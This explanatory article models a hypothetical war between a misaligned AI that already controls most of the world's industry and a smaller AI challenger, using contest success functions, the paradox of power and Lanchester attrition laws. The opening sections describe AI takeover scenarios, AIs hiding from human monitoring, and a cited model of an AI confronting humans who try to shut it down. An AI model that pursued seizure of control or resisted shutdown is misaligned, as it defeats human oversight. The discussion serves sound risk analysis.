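# Resource ratios and contest models for war between AI-run industrial bases

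## Who would be fighting, and what is being compared?

A war between AI-run industrial bases is a hypothetical conflict in which AI systems direct the mines, power plants, factories and weapons on both sides. The idea comes from research on the dangers of advanced AI, where a common worry is that a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, could seize control of the world. Most writing on the subject ends with the seizure. The scenario here begins afterward, when one misaligned AI runs most of the world's industry. Some years later, a second, much smaller AI-run power appears and goes to war with it. The question is whether the smaller power could achieve anything by fighting.

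The first AI might have won by force, by fraud, or because people handed it one function after another until it ran everything. The newcomer might be a system that a surviving human group built in secret, or a copy that broke away, and its goals might be good or bad. The case of an aligned newcomer, one that wants what its makers wanted, attracts the most interest because it would give people a second chance. *The polarity problem*, an essay on whether one AI would defeat all others or several would coexist, supposes that one in ten artificial general intelligences (AIs able to do roughly any work that humans do) turns out aligned. If each new arrival had those odds independently, the first would probably be misaligned, and the chance of at least one aligned AI among the next seven would be slightly better than even. An aligned newcomer would be little help, though, if it couldn't survive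 against the AI already in control.

The *incumbent* is the side that already controls most energy, factories and materials. The *challenger* is the smaller side, which tries to defeat, outlast or outgrow the incumbent. Each has an *industrial base*: the mines, power plants, factories, machines and transport that produce goods, including more of themselves. The *resource ratio*, R, is the incumbent's productive resources divided by the challenger's, so if R = 10, the incumbent outproduces the challenger ten to one. An *effectiveness multiplier* is how many units of the opponent's resources one unit of a side's own resources can match. If the drones from one of the challenger's factories can hold off the drones from five equal incumbent factories, the challenger's multiplier is 5. In the simplest models, the sides are evenly matched when the challenger's multiplier equals R. Some combat models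 give numbers more weight, so the challenger needs a higher multiplier.

The multiplier can just as well favour the incumbent. It has had longer to do research, and more machines to do it with.

### Who has asked the question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the central term, *decisive strategic advantage*, in 2014. An actor has this advantage when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition that opens *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. The advantage is relative to its surroundings, so a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 might not win it today. Domination may also require safety from future attacks, so an incumbent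 that beat everybody alive on the day of its takeover could still lack the advantage against a later challenger.

Many people think nobody would be fighting. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements by what the experts expect of very advanced AI. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor to develop it to keep extending its lead, because its AI does the research that improves its AI, and then to disarm its rivals easily and shut down every other AI programme. If they are right, no challenger is ever built. Holders of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without ever yielding weapons that let one actor prevail over all others, so there would be no incumbent. A war between a large and a small AI-run power requires a case in between, in which one actor takes over but fails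 to keep its monopoly on advanced AI.

Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that AIs of merely human ability could defeat humanity, because what matters is the total number and resources on each side. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and that earnings and better software could raise the number into the billions. Applied to a contest between two AIs, the same reasoning suggests that the challenger would be at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, similarly reasoned from historical cases that a lead can become decisive even if AI progresses gradually, though he called this an argument by analogy and, after feedback, promised a much improved version.

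Formal models have come close to this question without modelling a fight decided by relative strength. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an AI agent faces some probability in each period that humans will try to shut it down, and it can choose to "confront" them at a one-off cost C. The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so relative strength doesn't affect the outcome. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a resource split in which humans hold a share x of one unit and the AI holds 1 − x, but the two sides bargain over these resources rather than fight with them. If the talks fail, each side loses a fixed fraction of what it could otherwise have had, and that fraction is the same however the resources were split. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) includes rival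 AIs, but they compete for humans, who can leave a predatory AI for a milder one. This limits how much each AI steals.

The closest existing study, RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), simulates a leader and a follower in AI under a wide range of assumptions and finds two stable patterns. In one, copying and the friction of building things erode the lead. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. The follower's efforts achieve far more while the gap is small, and a challenger that appears only after the incumbent is entrenched has, by definition, missed that chance. However, the two sides in the simulation compete through investment and cannot attack each other's power plants.

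Work on quality against quantity amounts to little more than a thought experiment. *Can AI quantity beat AI quality* sets Alice, who has a few advanced AIs, against Bob, who has many simple ones. Alice can concentrate on only a few targets at a time, and if she does not stop Bob early, his numbers eventually overwhelm her. The author finds no clear winner and suggests building a playable version.

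None of these works models two AI-run sides with unequal industry, each able to destroy the other's factories, so any conclusions about that contest have to come from neighbouring fields: the economics of conflict, the mathematics of attrition, the record of past wars, and the study of how fast industry can grow.

### Why one ratio is not enough

The value of R depends on what is counted. It can compare *stocks*, the weapons, factories and machines that exist at a given moment, or *flows*, what each side produces per year. Armies fight the first weeks of a war with stocks and depend more on flows the longer the war lasts.

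Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the incumbent starts with 1,000 weapons and builds 100 a year, while the challenger starts with 10 and builds 10 a year. The ratio of stocks is 100:1 and the ratio of flows is 10:1. Ignoring losses, the incumbent would have 55 weapons for each of the challenger's after one year, 25 after five years and about 18 after ten. The challenger's relative position improves every year it survives. If it instead had a fair-sized arsenal but hardly any factories, its position would worsen over time and it would want to strike at once.

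The stock of industrial robots grows by less than the flow of new installations, because some new robots replace old ones. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, reported that 5 million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, and that factories had installed over 600,000 that year (IFR 2026). The stock therefore grew by only about 410,000, so close to a third of the new robots were replacements. A side that also loses machines to enemy fire needs a large flow just to maintain its stock. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), China has about 2 million robots at work, some two-fifths of the world's stock. Its share of the flow was larger, at 54 percent of all installations in 2024.

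Which good we compare matters even more than whether we compare stocks or flows. American factories installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and the federation estimates that China installed about ten times as many. But the United States has the world's largest economy by gross domestic product (GDP), with about a quarter of the total. Whether robot installations or GDP belongs in a model of war depends on what the war would consume.

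In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, distrusts GDP in particular because he expects machines that build machines to make goods exponentially cheaper. Dollar totals would then lose their meaning just when industry grows fastest. He counts physical output instead, and argues that military power depends on how much a side builds, whatever the price. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what every industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment that each industry holds, so the method keeps flows and stocks separate. American planners adopted it after the Second World War to estimate how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

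Even physical output is not a single quantity. Forethought points out that growth needs roads, solar panels, robots and the Dutch firm ASML's chipmaking machines all at once, and that no country today makes every essential input. In its illustration, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third for a while. A challenger might have a tenth of the incumbent's steel and electricity and no advanced chip plants. R would then be 10 for armour plate and, once the challenger's stockpile ran out, infinite for chips. The ratio that limits the challenger is the one for its scarcest essential input. The incumbent may have such a gap too, and a challenger would look for it.

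### Four aims

"Winning" could mean at least four things to a challenger, and they call for very different amounts of strength.

Conquest is the hardest goal because the challenger must break the incumbent's forces and then take or wreck an industrial base many times the size of its own, wherever that base is. All of the incumbent's surplus counts against the challenger.

The challenger survives as long as the incumbent fails to destroy it completely. Karnofsky thought that a large AI population could live in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, or spread itself over many sites. He was describing AIs hiding from humans, who could monitor less than an AI incumbent could, so his argument only partly applies here. The challenger still needs some part of itself that would take too many resources to find and destroy, and whether it has one may depend more on geology and sensors than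 on R.

A threat of unacceptable loss depends on the absolute number of weapons that can reach their targets. Karnofsky remarked that an AI stronghold might acquire enough destructive power to make humans hesitate to attack it, as many fairly small countries have done. The EA Forum entry likewise notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction. If a hundred warheads would ruin whatever the incumbent values, then a hundred that survive its attack and get through its defences are enough, whether it owns ten times the challenger's factories or a hundred times. R still affects how many get through, because a richer incumbent can build more interceptors and launch more strikes on launchers. Judging how many warheads are enough also requires knowing what the incumbent values.

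Last, the challenger might outgrow the incumbent without beating it in battle. Forethought's essay examines this route for countries. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant. But if growth speeds up with size, as Forethought expects once AI can supply labour, the larger economy pulls away. A bloc that starts with more than half of world output can then end up with nearly all of it, and at R = 10 the incumbent has far more than half.

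The smaller side still has two ways to catch up. It can copy technology that the leader developed at great expense, which Forethought considers the strongest objection to its own argument. It can also take resources that nobody has claimed, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Both take time, so a challenger that hopes to outgrow the incumbent must survive long enough to do so.

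### How far off is AI-run industry?

No AI system today could be either side in such a war. The clearest standard for one that could be comes from *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Self-sufficient AI* describes a population of AIs that, together with its chips, power plants, mines and robots, could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The population would have to repair whatever breaks, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the power stations to run them. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

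In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she illustrated how far off this is. She wrote that removing all the people from farming, or any other major sector, would cut its output by 100 percent today, just as it would have in the year 1000. She calls the point when the loss would first be less than 100 percent "adequacy".

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, debated the forecast with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, and their estimates are decades apart. Lee gives AI self-sufficiency less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, has a median estimate of fifty years, and puts a 10 or 20 percent chance on its never happening. He argues partly that robots still struggle to pick things up without crushing them, but he puts more weight on durability. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor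 makes no money, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine in a Taiwanese chip plant from failing.

Cotra answers that firms have strong incentives to train AIs on those tasks, and that a clever enough system could relearn them by trial and error. She thinks the brains of today's robots are a bigger obstacle than their bodies. Binder agrees with her about bodies, pointing out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, and that amputees farm and weld with a two-pronged hook. These arguments don't fully answer Lee's point about repair.

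*China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao 2026) quotes an industry official who said that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, 97 percent of the world total. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu 2026) gives a figure little more than half as large for the same six months. Lee speaks of needing 100 million to a billion good, repairable robots. If yearly production doubled every year from the higher count, the running total would pass 100 million in a little over ten years, and starting from the lower count would delay that by less than a year. The difference between the two counts therefore matters little, provided that production keeps doubling and the robots last long enough to accumulate into a workforce.

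Cotra allows that AIs might take over and keep firm control while people still do key physical jobs, and she guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of such workers. An industrial base like that would depend on people, who could flee, starve or change sides.

### The two running cases

Two resource ratios, R = 10 and R = 100, are enough to test each model of war. R = 10 is a little larger than the ratio of the American economy to the British one. The table shows both ratios as shares and as numbers of robots, assuming the two sides divided the world's present 5 million industrial robots between them.

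| | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's share of the combined resources | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Challenger's industrial robots | about 455,000 | about 49,500 |
| Incumbent's industrial robots | about 4,545,000 | about 4,950,000 |
| Multiplier the challenger needs to fight level, on the simplest bookkeeping | 10 | 100 |

The incumbent looks much the same in both columns, and nearly all the difference is in the challenger. At 100:1, the challenger has about as many robots as American factories install in sixteen months, and it must use them to mine, smelt, generate power, make chips and build weapons. The incumbent has almost five million robots for the same industries. Lee said of human labour that if a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be at that mine, and the same applies to robots.

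## How does a resource ratio become a chance of winning?

Economists who study conflict use a *contest success function* to model how resources affect the outcome. This formula calculates each side's probability of winning from both sides' fighting efforts. The most widely used one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on lobbying. In his model, lobbyists spend money to win a government favour, and the one who spends the most is the most likely to get it, but never certain to. Researchers have since applied the formula to lawsuits, advertising, patent races, sport and war.

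### The ratio form

Call the challenger's effort x and the incumbent's effort y. In Tullock's formula, known as the *ratio form*, the challenger's chance of winning is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The number m is the *decisiveness exponent*, which sets how much an advantage in effort raises a side's chance of winning. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, the side with the larger effort always wins. Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that Lanchester's attrition equations, covered in the next section, amount to the case of unlimited m.

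If both sides commit everything they have, then y is R times x, and the formula shrinks to p = 1/(1 + R^m). The challenger's odds are then:

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 24% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| R = 100 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million |

Raising the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 changes the chance of winning as much as doubling m does, because 100 is the square of 10. An analyst who doesn't know whether m is 1 or 2 is therefore as uncertain about that chance as one who doesn't know whether the ratio is 10:1 or 100:1.

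With m = 1 the contest is a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket, so at 10:1 the incumbent holds ten of the eleven tickets. Some real contests work like this. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a result by Baye and Hoppe about firms that each pay for a number of research trials. Every trial yields an idea of random value, the firm with the best idea wins the patent, and each firm's chance of winning follows the ratio form with m = 1. If a war between two AIs were decided by which found the better weapon, and their experiments were equally good, the challenger would have about a 9 percent chance of winning at 10:1.

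Jia and colleagues interpret the exponent m as a measure of luck. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. For one family of random factors, the chance of winning follows the ratio form exactly, and m is lower when the factors vary more. A lower m helps the weaker side, so a weak challenger should prefer a war with frequent accidents, failed launches and intelligence errors.

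In 1996 the economist Stergios Skaperdas derived this formula from properties that any sensible contest function might have. The chances should add up to one, more effort should improve a player's chances, and only the players' efforts should matter, not who they are. A contest among some of the players should work like the contest among all of them, and the odds between two players should not depend on a third player's effort. These assumptions imply that the formula has the form f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)), where f is some increasing function. To get f(x) = x^m, he added *scale invariance*, which means that multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the chances unchanged.

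The assumption that only effort matters can be relaxed by giving the challenger an effectiveness multiplier E, so that its effort x counts as Ex. When E equals R, the two sides' effective efforts are equal and p is one half for any m. A challenger with half the multiplier it needs for even odds (5 at 10:1, or 50 at 100:1) wins 41 percent of the time if m = 0.5, 33 percent if m = 1, 20 percent if m = 2 and 6 percent if m = 4. With twice the multiplier it needs, it wins 59, 67, 80 and 94 percent of the time. A higher m therefore favors the side with the larger effective effort, even if that side has fewer resources.

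Weights from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some papers put the weight outside the power. Jia and colleagues write the chance of winning as ax^m/(ax^m + y^m), and Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, use the same form to represent the benefit of a defensive position. Even odds then require a = R^m. At 10:1 with m = 2, the challenger needs a weight of 100, which still represents a tenfold physical superiority.

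### What happens when both sides grow

Scale invariance is a strong assumption. It implies that ten drones against a hundred have the same chance as ten million against a hundred million. Hirshleifer offered an alternative, the *difference form*, in which the gap between the efforts matters and the ratio does not:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k takes the place of m, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. In his illustrations, Hirshleifer fixed the opponent's effort at 100 and set k at 0.02 or 0.04. The table uses 0.02, which makes the chance of winning less sensitive to differences in effort, and compares the results with the ratio form at m = 1.

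| Challenger's effort | Incumbent's effort | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 14% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 1 in 66 million |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 12% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 400 million |

At the smaller scale, the challenger's chance of winning is almost the same at odds of 10:1 as at 100:1, and a challenger that makes no effort still has a 12 percent chance. Hirshleifer thought this reasonable where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A victor must find whatever the loser has left, which takes effort even if nobody shoots back. He also liked the difference form because each extra unit of effort is worth more than the one before until the two sides are equal, which he believed fitted military experience. In the ratio form, these increasing returns end before equality, at 58 percent of the opponent's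 effort when m = 2, and never occur when m is 1 or less.

Under the difference form, a tenfold increase on both sides cuts the challenger's chance of winning from 14 percent to 1 in 66 million, even though the ratio of resources stays the same. If both industrial bases doubled every year, this would take three years and four months. A challenger that grows as fast as the incumbent loses nothing by waiting under the ratio form, but under the difference form it should fight early or find some other protection before the absolute gap widens.

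The size of this effect depends on k staying fixed, which there is little reason to expect. The value of k depends on the units in which we count effort and on how much luck there is. Ewerhart (2021) notes in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that several authors have proposed modifying the formula because it handles changes of scale poorly. If luck grew in proportion to the forces, k would fall tenfold as efforts rose tenfold, and the challenger would keep its 14 percent chance. If the war consisted of many independent engagements, luck would grow only with the square root of their number, and the challenger's chance at 10:1 would drop to about 0.3 percent. The better assumption may depend on how alike the machines are. A software flaw that disables every drone of one type is a single chance event, however many drones there are, so an incumbent with a uniform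 arsenal gives its rival a better chance than one with a varied arsenal.

Draws raise the same issue, and they matter to a challenger that only wants to survive. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula with a constant s added to the denominator. One can think of s as the effort of a third contestant, Nature, whose win is a draw for the other two. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) derives related formulas from axioms, for contests in which someone has an advantage before making any effort. With m = 1, s = 100, and efforts of 10 and 100, the challenger wins about 5 percent of the time and draws about 48 percent, so it avoids defeat about 52 percent of the time. If both efforts grow tenfold, it wins about 8 percent and draws about 8 percent, and its chance of avoiding defeat falls to about 17 percent. At a ratio of 100:1, with initial efforts of 1 and 100,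 the same growth cuts that chance from about 50 to 10 percent.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

So far we have assumed that both sides put all their resources into fighting. Usually they wouldn't, since resources spent on fighting produce nothing else. Hirshleifer (1991) argued that this favours the weaker side, an effect he called the *paradox of power*. A poor contender has little output of its own to give up and much of its rival's to win, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting and often ends up relatively better off than it began.

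The simplest version of his model has an exact solution. Let the challenger own 1 unit of resources and the incumbent R units. Each splits its resources between fighting, x for the challenger and y for the incumbent, and production. Everything produced goes into a common pot of size 1 + R − x − y, and the ratio form with m = 1 divides the pot. The challenger therefore receives

(x / (x + y)) × (1 + R − x − y)

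Raising x gives the challenger a larger share of a smaller total. The challenger should stop raising x when the gain and the loss balance, which happens when y(1 + R − x − y) = x(x + y). For the incumbent, the condition is x(1 + R − x − y) = y(x + y). Both can hold only if x = y, and substituting gives x = y = (1 + R)/4.

So each side spends a quarter of the *combined* resources on fighting, and they share the pot equally despite starting unequal. At 2:1, this takes three quarters of everything the challenger owns and three eighths of what the incumbent owns. At 3:1 it takes all the challenger has, and there the even split ends. Beyond that point the challenger can only put in its single unit. Setting x = 1 in the incumbent's condition gives (1 + y)² = 1 + R, so the incumbent spends √(1 + R) − 1 and the challenger's share is

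p = 1 / √(1 + R)

The challenger's share of the pot is 30 percent when the incumbent starts with 10 times its resources, and 10 percent when the incumbent starts with 100 times. The incumbent devotes only 23 percent of its resources to fighting in the first case and 9 percent in the second, because making more weapons would reduce its output by more than they would win. After the pot is divided, the incumbent is about 2.3 times as rich as the challenger in the first case and nine times as rich in the second.

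Repeating the calculation with other exponents gives the following shares for the challenger:

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 43% | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| R = 100 | 24% | 10% | 3% | 0.85% |

Hirshleifer added that the richer side extends its lead if conflict is decisive enough. In this version, that happens once the exponent m exceeds about 3.0 for a starting ratio of 10:1, or about 3.7 for 100:1. With m = 4, an incumbent that began ten times richer ends fifteen times richer.

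All these figures depend on the incumbent holding back some of its resources. If it commits everything, the challenger's chance at m = 1 falls from 30 to 9 percent at 10:1, and from 10 to 1 percent at 100:1. The incumbent in Hirshleifer's model holds back because the prize is one period's output, and committing everything to fighting would leave no output to win. That reason may not apply to an AI fighting a rival that might destroy it, because it is defending much more than one year's output.

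Mehlum and Moene (2005), in *Fighting against the odds*, studied struggles in which the winner also gains an edge in later struggles, for instance by controlling the army and police. They found that this can overturn the conclusions of one-shot models, and that fighting may grow fiercer as the sides become less equal. The calculation above can include this edge by adding V, the value of staying in control afterward, to the winner's prize. The incumbent then spends √(1 + R + V) − 1, and it commits everything once V reaches R(1 + R). If one period is a year, that is ten years of the two sides' combined output at 10:1 and a hundred years' at 100:1. Permanent control of the world seems worth well over ten years of output, so at 10:1 the 9 percent figure looks much more realistic than the 30 percent one. At 100:1, if staying in control is worth ten years of combined output, the challenger's chance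 of winning falls to 3 percent.

A challenger could still profit if the incumbent was slow to notice the threat, needed its forces elsewhere, or could not convert chip plants into weapons factories in time. But the paradox of power is supposed to hold even against an opponent without these mistakes or frictions.

In the difference form, both sides can disarm if the prize is small compared with the role of luck. In the ratio form they never can, because whoever then built a single weapon would win everything. Hirshleifer worked an example of the difference form, with k = 0.04, in which victory is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side with more to gain spends about 66, while its opponent spends nothing and still keeps about 7 percent of the prize. Ewerhart, who solved the model completely, found an intermediate case that he calls insurgency. One side keeps up a steady commitment,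 and its opponent mostly does nothing but occasionally commits more than that steady amount. However, his weaker party is the one with less at stake, and its budget is unlimited. A challenger with a tenth of the incumbent's resources could fight this way only while the incumbent committed less than a tenth of its own.

### Estimating the exponent from battles

Everything above depends on m, but hardly anyone has tried to measure it in war. The main attempt is Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009), which uses 315 European battles from Bodart's 1908 compilation, with armies of 1,000 to 260,000 men. Hwang describes the battles as seventeenth-century, although about a third belong to the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. Each record gives the winner, the loser and the size of their armies. Hwang picked one army from each battle at random and estimated how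 its chance of winning rose with its relative size, controlling for the armies and war involved. The exponent was 0.70, with a standard error of 0.12. When he instead entered each battle twice, once from each side, he got 0.80.

For the Second World War he used 188 engagements between Allied and German forces from the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who spent decades turning battles into numbers. The exponent was 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68. Applied to the running cases, with both sides fully committed, the two estimates are worlds apart:

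| | Exponent | Outcomes predicted correctly | Challenger's chance at 10:1 | Challenger's chance at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older European battles | 0.70 | 68% | 17% | 3.8% |
| Second World War | 3.42 | 84% | 0.04% | 1 in 7 million |

Hwang also built a formula that contains both forms as special cases. One of its parameters is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form, and he estimated it at 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22. Jia and Skaperdas accept his conclusion that the ratio form suits the older battles. This is the best evidence for scale invariance, and so for the idea that a challenger can grow alongside the incumbent without losing its chance, but it comes from the age of muskets. Dupuy's figures give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, not the amounts, so nobody can use them to test whether absolute size mattered by the 1940s.

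Part of the gap between the exponents of 0.70 and 3.42 may come from how Hwang measured strength, so the gap alone does not show that industry made war five times more decisive. Hwang used headcounts for the older battles and combat power scores for the later ones. A headcount leaves out guns, training and supplies, and random error of this kind tends to pull an estimated exponent toward zero. Jia and colleagues consider this a general problem, because researchers cannot observe effort directly and the soldiers, casualties or money they substitute for it distort the result.

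The combat power ratios in the later data run from about 0.13 to 7.5, with a median of 1, so no engagement was as lopsided as 10:1. The figures in the table extend a curve well past the last observed point, and at 100:1 they have little basis beyond the curve's formula.

The result of a contest can also affect the effort put into it, which causes another problem. Jia and Skaperdas point out that a side that is clearly winning may send fewer troops, and a side that is clearly losing may give up. In a study of basketball, Jia dealt with this by excluding every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and every game after 31 March, when some teams already knew where they would finish. War has no similarly simple rule for which battles to exclude. Commanders also choose whether to fight. An outnumbered commander usually retreats unless he has some advantage not counted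 in troop numbers, such as a river in front of him, so the outnumbered armies that did fight probably won more often than a typical army of their size would have.

Dupuy's larger collection of battles also includes experts' ratings of qualities such as leadership, morale and intelligence. Jia and Skaperdas report that Rotte and Schmidt (2002) used it to estimate how these qualities affect an attacker's chance of success. Raising the attacker's force ratio by one, say from 2:1 to 3:1, improved that chance by about 5 percentage points, while better leadership improved it by 45. Superior technology made no detectable difference. If accurate, these results are encouraging for a small challenger with a better commander, but the historians who rated the commanders knew who had won. Jia and Skaperdas cite other work suggesting that the resulting bias is mild, because few of the rated qualities correlate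 closely with victory, but a 45-point effect for leadership is still suspect.

The data also can't easily settle which formula is right. In fields with far more observations than military history, researchers comparing the formulas have contradicted one another, and one survey that Jia and colleagues quote concluded that distinguishing between the formulas would take an unrealistic amount of data. The formulas barely differ when the sides are nearly equal, as they are in most observations, but differ enormously at 10:1. Rotte and Schmidt also divide warfare since 1600 into seven periods of technology, each of which might have its own exponent. Fighting between AI-run forces would presumably begin an eighth period, for which there is no battle data.

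These exponents describe battles, and a war usually has more than one. Suppose the challenger is at a 10:1 disadvantage, m is 0.70 in each battle, and the first side to win three battles wins the war. The challenger's chance falls from 17 percent for a single battle to 3.5 percent for the war, as if the exponent had doubled to about 1.4. At 100:1 it falls from 3.8 percent to 0.05 percent. This assumes that the result of one battle doesn't affect the next. If the loser of the first battle enters the second with fewer forces, an early defeat lowers the challenger's chance further, while an early victory might give it captured factories and a better ratio for the next battle.

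## How much better must a smaller force fight?

Contest success functions give the weaker side some chance of winning at any ratio. Under Lanchester's laws, which correspond to an unlimited decisiveness exponent, a smaller force always wins if its fighting quality is above a certain threshold and always loses if it is below. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, proposed the laws in 1914 to show why forces should concentrate, and the Russian Mikhail Osipov published similar equations a year later.

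### Two laws of attrition

Let the challenger have x fighting machines and the incumbent y. Suppose that every machine can see and shoot at every opponent, that each challenger machine destroys a opponents per day, and that each incumbent machine destroys b. The forces then shrink at the rates

dx/dt = −b y
dy/dt = −a x

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves a x dx = b y dy. Integrating both sides gives

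a x² − b y² = constant

This quantity stays constant throughout the fight. If it starts positive, x can never reach zero, so the incumbent's force runs out first. Under this *square law*, a side's fighting strength is the quality of its machines multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

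The *linear law* applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does. A shell is likelier to hit something when more machines stand in the area, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers too:

dx/dt = −b x y
dy/dt = −a x y

The same steps give a x − b y = constant, so a force's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. Lanchester thought this law also described ancient hand-to-hand combat, a series of one-on-one duels.

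The effectiveness multiplier is E = a/b. The incumbent starts with R times as many machines, so the challenger wins if E exceeds R under the linear law or R² under the square law. Osipov also considered an exponent of 1.5, between the linear and square laws.

| | Multiplier needed at 10:1 | Multiplier needed at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear law | 10 | 100 |
| Osipov's exponent of 1.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
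| Square law | 100 | 10,000 |

E covers toughness as well as firepower, so a machine that shoots ten times as fast and survives ten times as many hits has an E of 100. It could match a hundred ordinary machines attacking one at a time, but only ten attacking together.

Under the square law, an incumbent with a 10:1 advantage in numbers and machines of equal quality destroys the whole opposing force and loses half a percent of its own, compared with 10 percent under the linear law. If each machine destroys one opponent a month, the fight under the square law lasts three days at 10:1 and about seven hours at 100:1.

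Luck hardly helps a much smaller force. If machines destroy each other at random moments, at the average rates in the equations, one machine against ten of equal quality wins about one fight in 40 million under the square law and one in 1,024 under the linear law. The smaller side's odds are even worse when both forces are larger but the ratio is the same. Chance matters more when the sides are nearly equal. Brian McCue's *Beyond Lanchester*, as described by the Dupuy Institute, shows that the square law is unstable, so the end state it predicts is one of the least likely.

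The linear law's milder requirement of 10 assumes that both forces cover equal areas. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay 2005) points out that blind fire loses effect in proportion to the area over which the enemy disperses. If both forces instead spread out at the same density, a shell from either side is equally likely to hit, but the incumbent fires ten times as many, so the requirement goes back up to 100.

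Crowding, by contrast, helps the smaller force. A vastly larger force may be unable to bring all its machines to bear, and *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation* (Das, Sati and Gupta, 2026) mentions a correction by Robert Helmbold for this inefficiency. In a simple version from MacKay, only about as many incumbent machines can fire as there are challenger machines. If this lasts until the challenger has lost half its force and the square law then takes over, a multiplier of about 27 is enough at 10:1, and about 450 at 100:1. Long-range weapons would reduce the crowding and so raise the multiplier needed.

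### Fighting the incumbent in pieces

Under the square law, a small force does better if it can fight a large one in parts, which soldiers call *defeat in detail*. MacKay gives an example that roughly follows the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. One side has twice as many units, and the other side's units are three times as effective. The larger side wins because doubling its numbers makes it four times as strong, which outweighs the threefold difference in effectiveness. If the smaller side can fight the larger side's two halves one after the other, it wins and keeps 58 percent of its force.

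Suppose a challenger with a force of 1 faces an incumbent with a force of 10 and equal quality. If the incumbent's force arrives in N equal pieces that fight one at a time, destroying each piece uses up (10/N)² of the challenger's squared strength, and destroying all of them uses up N × (10/N)² = 100/N. The challenger starts with 1² = 1, so it wins only if N is greater than 100. At 100:1, N must be greater than 10,000. If the challenger has a quality multiplier of E and the incumbent's force is R times as large, the condition becomes E × N > R². A challenger with a multiplier of 5 therefore needs the incumbent's force to arrive in more than 20 pieces at 10:1.

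With 200 pieces, the challenger wins and keeps 71 percent of its force, but if each machine destroys one opponent a month, the campaign takes about a year. The united incumbent would win in three days. Throughout the challenger's campaign, the pieces that are not fighting must not help those that are or join together. Under the linear law, the challenger gains nothing by fighting the incumbent in pieces, since ten machines count the same together or apart.

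The challenger also has to decide where to attack. *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) studies a commander who divides a fixed force among separate battlefields, knows the enemy's strength at each, and cannot move units once the fighting starts. Under the square law, the commander destroys the most enemies by sending each battlefield either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out its defenders, with at most one battlefield getting something in between. The commander saves the most of their own force by sending everything to the weakest battlefield.

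These aims can require very different attacks. Suppose the incumbent spreads its force of 10 evenly over 20 sites. The challenger can send half its force to each of two sites, destroying a tenth of the incumbent's machines and losing all its own. Or it can send its whole force to one site, destroying a twentieth of the incumbent's machines and keeping 87 percent of its force. If it repeats the concentrated attack, it can clear four sites before its force runs out, which destroys twice as many machines but takes longer.

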